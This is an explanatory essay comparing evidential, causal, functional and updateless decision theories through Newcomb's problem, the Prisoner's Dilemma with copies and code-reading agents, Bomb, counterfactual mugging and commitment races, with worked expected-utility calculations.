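The argument from riches has lost some of its force, because causal theorists can now use it too. Wells constructed a game in which followers of EDT predictably end up poorer, although a fair coin gives everyone the same opportunities. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells had not described a single decision problem in which this was true. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) then offered a game meant to avoid Ahmed's objections. A player sees how a coin landed and announces "up" or "down". A demon who is excellent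 at predicting the player's plan hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. When the coin lands tails, an evidential player expects 44 from "down" and 34 from "up", so she says "down". But she always says "up" on heads, so her announcements reveal how the coin landed, and she averages 42. Some versions of CDT recommend always saying "up", which tells the demon nothing about the coin. A player who does this collects 400 whenever the coin lands heads and the demon guesses wrong, and she averages 127.

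Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists can't consistently treat greater average wealth as proof of rationality, and this seems right. He doesn't conclude that EDT is false. EDT would do better on average if the 400 were below 60, although that number doesn't affect what either theory recommends in the one choice where they differ. Without the appeal to average wealth, evidential theorists need another reason for Row to cooperate with her near-copy.

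CDT also has problems. Spencer and Wells favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but they think the dominance principle behind the usual argument for doing so is false. In one of their cases, an agent can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate the agent has put all the money in one box if the agent was expected to take the other, or $50 in each if the agent was expected to take the envelope. CDT never recommends the envelope, because whatever the agent believes, at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more. But an agent who takes a box will probably find it empty, so Spencer and Wells say she should take the envelope.

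A more abstract difficulty is what Row may hold fixed. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, imagines someone who is confident in a particular deterministic theory of physics. If she can bet on the theory by raising her hand, she should raise it. Now suppose instead that she would slightly prefer to keep her hand down, but very much wants the world in 1900 to have been in a state that, under the theory, leads to her raising it today. She can't affect 1900, so by the two-boxer's reasoning she should keep it down. Elga proves that no theory can give both answers if it values each act by its expected utility on the supposition that she performs it. The standard versions of CDT all work this way, so their defenders have to give up one of the two answers.

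EDT's critics have also found a replacement for the smoking lesion. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a prisoner, John, whose captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light in his cell indicates the result with 90% accuracy, red for tails and green for heads. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, whatever the coin shows. The captors then erase his memory, and he is certain that he decides the same way each time he sees red. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, he might be in the second round with a light he has already rigged, so red is weaker evidence of torture. An evidential theorist therefore pays, even though paying has no effect on the coin.

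Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the example depends on disputed views about how people should reason when they don't know which round they are in. If it succeeds, it counts against EDT but not against taking one box or cooperating with a copy, because a theory can recommend both without recommending that John pay. Their main example of such a theory is functional decision theory, one of the logical decision theories.

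## Functional decision theory and logical dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. They wanted a single rule under which people would cooperate with a twin and take one box in Newcomb's problem, but also smoke in the lesion problem. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that maps a player's beliefs, goals and observations to an action. Anyone who computes the function on the same inputs gets the same action. So when Row considers defecting, she should imagine the function outputting "defect" wherever someone computes or accurately predicts it, including in her twin's cell.

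### Two calculators

If two working calculators on opposite sides of the world are both adding 6288 and 1048, and you see one display 7336, you can be fairly sure the other does too. They may have different designs, and neither affects the other, but both displays depend on what 6288 + 1048 equals. This is logical dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence.

If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic separately, their calculators would agree just as well as calculators on Earth do. The agreement therefore doesn't require a common cause, such as the history that calculators on Earth share.

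Mere correlation is different from this wider kind of dependence. Suppose a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Causal influence, however, is a special case of it. A scribe who copies down the Paris calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different.

A cosmic ray might change a digit on one display, which would weaken the inference from one calculator to the other but not eliminate it. Newcomb's predictor is like a slightly unreliable second calculator. She has an accurate model of how the agent decides, though she doesn't make the decision herself.

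### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write all three theories in the same form. To work out the expected utility E(u) of an action a, the agent makes a different supposition in each theory:

- EDT uses E(u | Obs = x, Act = a);
- CDT uses E(u | Obs = x, do(Act = a));
- FDT uses E(u | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a)).

Obs stands for what she has observed, x is the particular observation, and Act is her physical act. As before, do( ) sets something to a chosen value and updates only what depends on it. The full formula for FDT is:

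FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(u | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

Here argmaxₐ means "the available action a that makes what follows as large as possible". P is the agent's probabilities for the ways the world might be. G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. The arrows represent only causation in CDT, but in FDT they also represent logical dependence, so a function's output can have its own node in the graph, with arrows to everything that computes or predicts it.

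The formula refers to itself, since FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides. On the left, it is the action the agent chooses. On the right, in quotation marks, it is a variable in her model that stands for that action before she knows what it is. This self-reference is harmless because a 1938 theorem by Stephen Kleene shows how to build a program that contains and uses an accurate description of itself.

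Row has observed nothing about Column, so for her CDT and FDT differ only in what goes inside do( ), which is her physical act in CDT and the output of her decision function in FDT. When an agent does observe something, x, the theories also treat x differently. A CDT agent updates her beliefs on x, whereas an FDT agent uses x only to help determine which function output she is choosing, and may imagine situations in which she would have observed something else.

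### The twin, the predictor and the lesion

Suppose Row knows that Column is a psychological twin who decides exactly as she does. Her graph has one point for the output of their shared function, with arrows to both of their acts. If she sets the output to "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets 3. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets 2. So she cooperates. In CDT she would intervene on her own act, which has no arrow to her twin's.

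If Column tosses a coin or always cooperates, no arrow runs from Row's function to his act either. Changing the function's output then changes only her own act, and she gains 2 by defecting, as in the dominance argument. FDT therefore gives her no general reason to cooperate.

Many opponents fall between these extremes. Let s be the probability that Column computes the same function as Row, and suppose that otherwise his choice has nothing to do with hers. Cooperating gains her 1 if he computes the same function (3 instead of 2) and loses her 2 if he doesn't, so she should cooperate when s > 2(1 − s), which means s is above two thirds. This fits the evidential threshold of 5/6, because when s is two thirds, Column matches her two thirds of the time by computing the same function and, on average, half of the remaining third by luck.

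EDT and FDT can still disagree about siblings. Row and her brother might reason quite differently, but may both carry a gene that inclines people to cooperate. If Row can't tell whether she has the gene, cooperating is evidence that her brother will cooperate too, and EDT recommends cooperating if that evidence is strong enough. FDT recommends defecting, because her decision function has no effect on the gene and her brother does not compute that function.

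In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If the agent sets her function's output to "one box", the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, and she expects $990,000. If she sets it to "both boxes", the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, and she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box.

Once she has worked this out, she is almost certain that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she still shouldn't take both boxes, because imagining that choice means imagining the function giving a different output, which the predictor would have foreseen. She doesn't believe her choice sends a signal into the past.

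The lesion, unlike the predictor, does not respond to any model of the agent's decision. It influences what she wants, and therefore which decision function she has, but changing that function's output doesn't change her chance of having the lesion. She expects the same risk of cancer either way, so she smokes. Yudkowsky had earlier suggested a way to distinguish the lesion from the predictor without using FDT. A causal theorist would gladly bind herself to take one box before the predictor makes a prediction, but would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because that wouldn't help her survive.

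Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should abandon the lesion problem, since it works only if the agent doesn't know her own desires. They prefer a case in which a predictor finds out whether a woman's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. If the house has no termites and she will pay, or if it has termites and she won't, the predictor sends her a letter demanding $1,000. An evidential theorist who receives the letter pays, because paying would be proof that the house has no termites. The tickle defence doesn't change this, since she would pay even if she knew her own desires perfectly. Under both CDT and FDT, she should refuse, because paying doesn't remove termites.

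### Supposing that a function gives another answer

If Row's function outputs "cooperate", that output is as necessary as 6288 + 1048 = 7336. Yet to evaluate defecting, she has to suppose that it outputs "defect". Philosophers call reasoning from an impossible supposition counterpossible reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of it. Their formula relies on a graph that shows what would change if the function's output changed, and they say that how to construct this graph is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They add that mathematicians manage something similar when they reason about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though it may turn out to be a necessary truth.

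Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The journal rejected it, and he later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He pointed out that when mathematicians suppose something false, they usually do so to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two would imply that the opaque box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars and a round square.

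A related problem is that Row presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while she supposes that her function outputs "defect", even though basic arithmetic implies that it outputs "cooperate". Her probabilities then break the ordinary rules, which do not allow her to be certain of some premises and deny what follows from them. Schwarz also asked what she should hold fixed, such as whether FDT would still give the same answers in other problems if it gave a different answer in this one.

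The calculator example shows that such a supposition could mean many things. According to *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay on this difficulty, supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 could mean that addition works differently for this one pair of numbers, or that the numeral 1048 stands for some other number. The consequences would differ in each case.

### The five-and-ten problem

A mathematician reasoning about an unproved conjecture doesn't yet know which answer is impossible, but an agent that knows its own source code may be able to work out what it will do, and therefore which of its options are impossible. Demski and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill to explain the problem this causes.

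An agent that uses EDT's conditional probabilities and is certain that it won't take the $5 can't calculate what to expect if it does, because that requires dividing zero by zero. An agent that relies on proofs can do worse. Suppose it knows its own code and the rules of its world, in which it receives whichever bill it takes. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would bring more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Consider this statement: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."

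1. Suppose the statement has a proof. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of the statement is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half is true too.
4. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that whoever can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So the agent proves it and takes the $5.

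An agent that searches for long enough will therefore always take the smaller bill, without making any logical mistake. Letting it act on the shortest proof it finds helps in a world this simple, but the misleading proof may be the shortest in a world that is harder to predict.

Making the agent slightly unsure of its own action doesn't reliably help either. It might believe that it would take the $10 only if its hardware had failed, and avoid the $10 for that reason. Forcing it to try each action occasionally gives it real experience of both, but an action can have different results as a rare accident than as a consistent choice. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The applicant might get away with a single random theft, but wouldn't be hired if they were disposed to steal.

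An agent with the right graph would avoid the trap, because setting its output to "take the $10" would lead to $10. Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent already has such a graph. The five-and-ten problem shows that an agent can't always get one by proving things about its own code.

### Whether two processes compute the same function

Row also has to know what counts as computing her function. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is often no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute the same function if people in that country use the sign the other way round, but different functions if the sign has its usual meaning. The calculators' physical properties don't settle which function they compute. He adds that, with enough freedom to interpret, part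 of the US economy might also compute the agent's decision function.

He also points out that a predictor needn't model anyone's reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor could do better than chance just by asking people where they come from. FDT then seems to recommend taking both boxes, although the appeal of taking one never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her prediction. There is also no sharp line between a predictor and a simple physical process like the lesion, so a tiny change in the process could reverse what FDT recommends.

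The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) sharpens this objection in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. In the post's example, one predictor checks for a gene, another runs a simulation, and they always make the same predictions. FDT recommends taking both boxes against the gene-checker but one box against the simulator, which seems arbitrary. A simpler theory would ask how well off Row would expect to be if she learned that her function outputs "cooperate", but it would be a version of EDT and would share EDT's advice not to smoke. If Row's twin is only nearly identical to her, it is also unclear what fact, other than how often they choose alike, could determine how far his function would change along with hers.

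*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply from July 2026 by a published decision theorist, accepts that the original formulation fails and replaces the question about sameness with a practical search. The agent begins with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for processes that match her own once she relabels their inputs and outputs, just as the two calculators match each other. She tests each match, for example by looking for inputs on which the processes differ. She acts on a match if doing so has higher expected utility than the causal act, after allowing for the chance that the match is false. A copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma passes this test. The gene doesn't, because nobody could show that it changes with her decision. Nobody has found a match with the US economy that she could use.

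From this, Row knows what to look for in Column, and the calculation with s above is a simple example of weighing a match by its probability. But she must still assume that choosing an output for herself also sets the output of the matching process. A causal theorist rejects that assumption even when the match is perfect. Under this reply, the advice for the gene and the simulation also still differs, so anyone who found that arbitrary will still object.

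### Whether followers of FDT do better

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers get more utility. They accept that someone could punish people for using FDT, so they limit the claim to what they call fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma. They could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they have no precise definition of fairness.

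Schwarz replied with the example of a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. The man thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, and he has a worse life than a causal theorist would. The outcome depends on what his father did, and a defender might call the problem unfair for that reason, but Row's payoff in the twin dilemma also depends on what her twin did.

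MacAskill thinks the comparison confuses which act is rational with what sort of person it is best to be. Causal theorists already separate these two questions when they discuss taking one box. Schwarz suggests that someone designing a successful agent could keep CDT and make the agent care about others. If each twin cared about the other's prison sentence as much as her own, staying silent would be the dominant choice under CDT, but the twins would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

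### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

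Under both CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. According to MacAskill, under FDT you should take Left. If your function outputs "Right", you almost certainly lose $100. If it outputs "Left", the box is almost certainly empty, because the predictor foresaw your choice. Left is therefore better by FDT's standard unless burning to death is at least a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. MacAskill thinks that under any plausible theory, people who are certain what each act will bring should choose the one with the best result, and FDT breaks this rule.

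One reply, in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), is that you aren't certain, because you might be the simulation. A simulated choice of Left burns nobody and keeps the real box empty. A commenter asked what happens if the predictor studies your brain without simulating it. In that case FDT's reason for taking Left seems unchanged, but you have no reason to think you might be simulated. Bentham's Bulldog objects that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and then you would know you aren't it.

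The original story also leaves out what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, and you would take Left when it looks safe, then seeing a bomb shows you that the predictor made a mistake, and you can take Right without giving anything up. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by having the predictor consider what you would do if you saw the bomb, and FDT still recommends Left in that version.

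Demski defended this answer in the discussion below MacAskill's critique. He judges a rule by how well it does on average over all the outcomes possible at the start of the problem, including the overwhelmingly likely one in which someone who would take Left finds no bomb. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares the predictor to an extortionist who attacks only companies that will pay. A company that never pays is usually left alone, but suffers badly if the extortionist misjudges it. Schwarz had already considered a similar case, in which someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. He called it insane to refuse, because by then the person is already being blackmailed.

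*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* separates the question of logical dependence, whether Row's decision bears on her twin's, from the question of whether she should keep to a rule she would have chosen before learning what she now knows. The dispute over Bomb concerns only the second question, so someone can take Right there and still cooperate with a twin. In the ordinary game, Row learns nothing about Column's decision before she acts, but if she can read his source code first, she has to answer both questions.

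## Updateless decision theory and what reading the other's code does

A player who reads the other's source code learns something before she acts. Ordinarily, she would update on what she learned by discarding the possibilities it rules out and picking the best act for those that remain. A player who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) instead chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make. She finds the policy that looked best before she observed anything, then takes the action it assigns to what she actually observed.

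### Ranking whole policies

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He describes a decision-maker as a program S, which takes an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S inside it. It may also run other programs that always return the same output as S, such as one that accurately predicts it. To evaluate an output, S works out how the world would run if S returned it. Usually S can't be certain, so Dai assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities, and he leaves open how this would work.

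McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the proposal out in symbols. In Dai's first version, UDT1, an agent that receives input X gives each output Y the value

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is its utility, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of that history if the agent returns Y on receiving X. Σ means adding up the results for all the histories. The revised version, UDT 1.1, gives a value to each policy f instead:

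EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Without looking at its input, X, the agent finds the policy with the highest value. It then looks up what that policy prescribes for X.

Neither formula discards the histories that X rules out, but an updateless agent can still learn from evidence, because its policy can specify different actions after different observations. In one of Dai's examples, a program predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy is to give red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw, then 4/9 if the first ball was red, and so on. An updating agent would give the same answers. The two methods can disagree when something besides the agent's own act depends on how it would respond to an observation, such as when someone predicts that response.

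Functional decision theory (FDT) treats observations the same way, but its published formula evaluates one output at a time, as UDT1 does. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that evaluates policies, and that the change matters in some problems with several agents.

### Two copies with different labels

Dai described such a problem in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy* (2010). Omega, a reliable predictor in many of these puzzles, tells you that it has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

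Suppose copy 1 follows UDT1 and wonders what choosing A would imply about copy 2. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and copy 1 gets nothing either way. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, both options look equally good, so copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and choose A too, so both get nothing.

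Under UDT 1.1, each copy compares four policies: both choose A, both choose B, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, or the reverse. The last two are equally good. Because the copies run the same code, they break the tie in the same way, and each carries out its part of the chosen policy. *UDT1.01*, a 2024 survey of the theory, likens an agent's versions in different situations to players who all want the same thing. Even such players can be stuck in a Nash equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another combination of choices.

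Dai offered the revision only for agents with the same code and preferences. A commenter asked what would happen if two agents with different code received the labels ♠ and ♣. The agents might list the symbols in different orders and so break the tie differently. The commenter thought this problem would disappear if each agent could read the other's code.

The revision is also impractical to compute directly because the number of policies grows so quickly. An agent with two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps would have to compare more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies.

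### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver rescues a traveller only if she expects to be paid later. Yudkowsky and Soares set the payment at $1,000 and the loss from dying at $1,000,000, and suppose that the driver judges people's intentions with 99% accuracy.

Once the traveller is in the city, both CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. Paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened, and it isn't evidence of one either, since the traveller already knows about it. But before the driver arrives, the two policies have very different values:

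- paying is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990;
- refusing is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

An updateless traveller therefore pays, even though the danger has passed.

The transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure. Both boxes are now see-through, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when it sees both boxes full. If the agent sees the million, CDT and EDT both recommend taking everything, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. But a 99% accurate predictor will usually foresee this and leave the second box empty, so an agent who always takes both boxes averages $11,000. An agent who leaves the $1,000 when the million is there, and takes it when the second box is empty, averages $990,010.

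An evidential theorist would pay for a blindfold here. If she couldn't see the money, she would be in the ordinary Newcomb problem, take one box and probably get rich. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, since people normally expect free information to do no harm. They also observe that many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suspect the difference comes from how vividly each story is told and from the feeling that it is wrong to cheat someone who saved your life.

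### Counterfactual mugging

In those two cases, a person who pays has usually received something for it. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, published in March 2009, five months before Dai's first post, describes a case in which the person who pays gets nothing. Omega tosses a fair coin, it lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You know that Omega is honest and that you will never meet it again.

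Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying loses $100. LessWrong's reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, though their followers would gladly have agreed to the deal in advance. Both theories therefore fail what *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* calls dynamic consistency, the condition that a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to carry out at every step.

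An updateless agent pays because her response to the request matters both when the coin lands tails and she has to give it, and when the coin lands heads and Omega predicts it. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says that she gives heads and tails equal weight throughout, so learning how the coin landed doesn't change her decision.

### Reading code as an observation

Row is in a similar position when she reads Column's code. Suppose Column has already read her code, and his program cooperates only if it predicts that she would cooperate after learning that he will. She works through his program and finds that it will cooperate. She can now get 5 by defecting or 3 by cooperating.

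The dominance argument was meant for a player who didn't know the other's choice. An evidential theorist in that position could resist it because her own choice was evidence about Column's. Once she has read that Column will cooperate, the probability that he cooperates is 1 whatever she does, so her choice is no longer evidence about his. If she updates on what she read, she defects. Column can foresee this by reading her code, so he defects, and each gets 2. Two evidential theorists who were near-copies and could not read each other's code would probably have earned 3 each.

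For an updateless player, this is the transparent Newcomb problem with different payoffs. Suppose Column predicts her response correctly with probability a. Before she reads anything, she compares two policies:

- cooperating if he cooperates, and otherwise defecting, is worth 3a + 2(1 − a) = 2 + a;
- defecting whatever he does is worth 2a + 5(1 − a) = 5 − 3a.

Row does better by cooperating only when Column cooperates than by always defecting if the reader's accuracy, a, is above 3/4. At 99% accuracy, the first policy is worth 2.99 and the second 2.03. The threshold is lower than the 5/6 that an evidential theorist needs against a near-copy she can't read, because if Column mistakenly defects, Row sees this in time to defect as well and gets 2 instead of 0.

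### What each theory recommends

The table shows how Row acts under each theory in a single game with the standard payoffs. She chooses an act, not her own code. All reading is complete and truthful, and every calculation finishes.

| What Row knows | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Column | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Column is her exact copy | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
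| Column's code, which can't read hers | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Each reads the other, and she knows his rule but not his action | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Each reads the other, and she knows his action | Defects | Defects | Cooperates if he does | Cooperates if he does |

If Row knows nothing about Column, and has no reason to think that her choice is evidence about his or that he computes the same function, defecting is worth 2 more under every theory. But an FDT player who knew nothing specific about Column would cooperate if she thought that most strangers probably used her function.

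A commenter on Dai's 2009 post imagined two people who each design a program to play one round, where neither program can see the other's code. If the designers themselves would defect, they should make their programs defect too, even if that means adding an exception to an updateless rule. To avoid such exceptions, the commenter suggested that a program do whatever its creator would have written down for the input it receives, given unlimited time to prepare an answer for every possible input. The program would then defect in this game but still pay in counterfactual mugging.

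The entries for **an exact copy** are the verdicts on the twin from the earlier sections. The EDT entry assumes that Row can't already predict her own choice.

If Row can read Column's code but his code can't read hers, she can work out what he will do, and nothing about him depends on her. The dominance argument therefore applies under every theory. The entries for FDT and UDT also assume that nobody else whose behaviour matters to her can find out how she treats him.

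**Row knows Column's rule but not his action.** Suppose Column's program cooperates exactly when it correctly finds that Row will cooperate, and she hasn't worked out what it found. A causal theorist reasons that he has already read her code, so nothing she does now can change the result. An evidential theorist treats her cooperation as proof that he found she would cooperate. An FDT or UDT player treats his finding as depending on her decision. Under evidential theory, FDT and UDT, she therefore compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 2 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

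**His action.** When Row learns Column's action as well as his rule, only EDT's recommendation changes. This is the case worked out above, with *a* set to 1.

FDT and UDT agree in every row because, with the standard payoffs, copies do best by acting alike. Suppose instead that exploiting a cooperator yields 7, and that the two copies are labeled 1 and 2. A player who doesn't yet know her label expects 3 from mutual cooperation. If copy 1 defects and copy 2 cooperates, she expects 3.5, the average of 7 and 0. UDT 1.1 therefore recommends the unequal policy, and copy 2 has to cooperate while knowing that it will get nothing. An FDT player who evaluates the output for each label separately may miss this policy.

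### A population with some unconditional cooperators

Other potential opponents may also read Row's code and object to how she would treat Column. In an example from Nate Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, one tenth of the players are rocks with the word "cooperate" written on them. The others cooperate with Row only if she cooperates with them and would also cooperate with a rock.

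Let r be the share of rocks. If Row cooperates with everyone, she always gets 3. If she exploits rocks, she gets 5 from each rock, but all the other players defect against her. The best she can do against them is to defect as well and get 2. Her average is then

5r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + 3r

Exploiting rocks is better only if this average is more than 3, which requires r to be above 1/3. With Soares's 10%, exploitation averages 2.3, so an updateless player cooperates with the rock in front of her. If half the population were rocks, exploitation would average 3.5 and she would defect against it.

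A player who updates ignores r because, once she has read that her opponent is a rock, she gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. So a player who understands UDT can't say how she would treat CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, until she knows who else reads her code and what they want from her.

Soares doubts that real populations are like this one. He expects few agents to punish the exploitation of unconditional cooperators, and he weights opponents by how much they have to offer. With such weights, exploiting an unconditional cooperator who has enough to offer can be worthwhile even if nearly everyone else punishes it. Suppose a game against a rock has payoffs k times as large as the others. Row gains 2k in each of those games by exploiting rocks, but loses 1 in each of the rest, so exploitation is worthwhile when 2kr > 1 − r. With 10% rocks, k has to be above 4.5.

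### Acting against one's present interest

UDT sometimes requires a player to give up something she could safely keep. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that people who take only one of two transparent boxes usually leave with a million, but he still calls their choice irrational, because anyone looking at two full boxes is guaranteed $1,000 more by taking both. A participant in the thread *Does this particular thought experiment really have any practical application?* makes a similar point about counterfactual mugging: someone who often gives pennies to beggars as a policy may come out ahead overall, but in a game played once, the commitment is worthless as soon as the coin lands tails.

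The usual reply is that Omega bases its payment on what you would do after tails, so someone who would abandon the policy at that point never had it. A commenter on Nesov's post asks the reader to imagine that the coin landed heads instead. Omega says it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would refuse to pay after tails. You would then wish you were the kind of person who pays, which means paying when the coin lands tails.

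This shows that the disposition is worth having, which causal theorists already accept, but not that paying is rational once it can bring no further benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory should recommend its own use, whereas CDT recommends that its followers stop using it for future problems of this kind. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, answer that it can be rational to plan one thing and later do another.

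*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* offers a compromise in which you commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. You can then agree with the critics that paying Omega is irrational and still pay, out of something like loyalty to your past self. The argument works only if nobody predicted you in detail before you committed. That seems a safe assumption for people but less so for programs, since someone may have read an earlier version of the code.

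The argument over the word "rational" makes little difference to Row if she knows that Column will read her code. Column responds to what her program will do, so a causal theorist who could write the program beforehand would want it to cooperate with him. The theories still disagree about what she should do if she had no chance to prepare and has already learned that he will cooperate.

### Which beliefs count as prior

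An updateless player also needs to know which beliefs to go back to. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet one of the two, and the chance that it is No-mega is p. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so refusing is better if p is above about 33%. If you then meet Omega, you know that you haven't met No-mega, but an updateless player still has to use the value of p from before the meeting.

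Another commenter replied that there could just as easily be a being who rewards the opposite behaviour, so the speculative possibilities roughly cancel out and the decision depends on Omega's offer. This is plausible, but it relies on a judgement about prior probabilities, which UDT does not provide. *UDT1.01* argues that research on the theory stalled partly because the prior has to contain an enormous amount of information about who predicts whom, and nobody explains where that information comes from.

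Choosing a prior over mathematical facts is even harder. Omega could replace the coin with a distant digit of pi and ask for $100 if the digit is even. One commenter on *VDT*, an April Fools' post about decision theory, argues that an agent who hasn't yet worked out the digit has good reason to adopt a policy of paying. The commenter thinks an agent who already knows the digit can consistently either pay or refuse.

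Column's code raises the same problem, because what it does when it reads Row's code is a mathematical fact, like the digit. If Row's prior beliefs already include the fact that his code will cooperate, it seems that none of her policies can change that, so she has a reason to defect. To benefit from being updateless, she has to evaluate her policies as if that result were still uncertain. Dai's formula leaves this to the agent's mathematical intuition, so it remains unclear how much Row should work out before she fixes her policy.

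### Races to commit first

If she fixes it early, she also gains an advantage over Column. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares the situation to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Column goes first in this sense if Row learns about his commitment before making her own, regardless of when he makes it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Column could write a program that cooperates with probability 0.7 if Row is certain to cooperate, and otherwise defects. If Row takes this program as fixed and treats its response as depending on her decision, she expects 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. She gives in and cooperates, and Column expects 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6. If Row had written the same program, neither player would be certain to cooperate, so both would defect and get 2.

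Row could avoid exploitation with a policy of refusing such demands. If Column read her policy before writing his program, he would do better to offer ordinary mutual cooperation. But Column has the same reason to fix his policy before he reads hers. Kokotajlo, whose main concern is advanced AI systems, argues that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and that agents may rush to do it before they have thought enough. Two agents might each resolve to punish unfair demands but disagree about what is fair. They could then be committed to a damaging conflict that neither wanted. Kokotajlo isn't certain that this would be a serious problem in practice.

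Soares argues that players who follow logical decision theories won't give in to threats. If someone makes a threat because it might work, the target has a reason to be known for refusing. The target has a reason to give in only if the threatener would carry out the threat even knowing that it would change nothing. Even then, as with the rocks, the right policy depends on how common such threateners are and on how many others would start making threats if they saw that threats worked.

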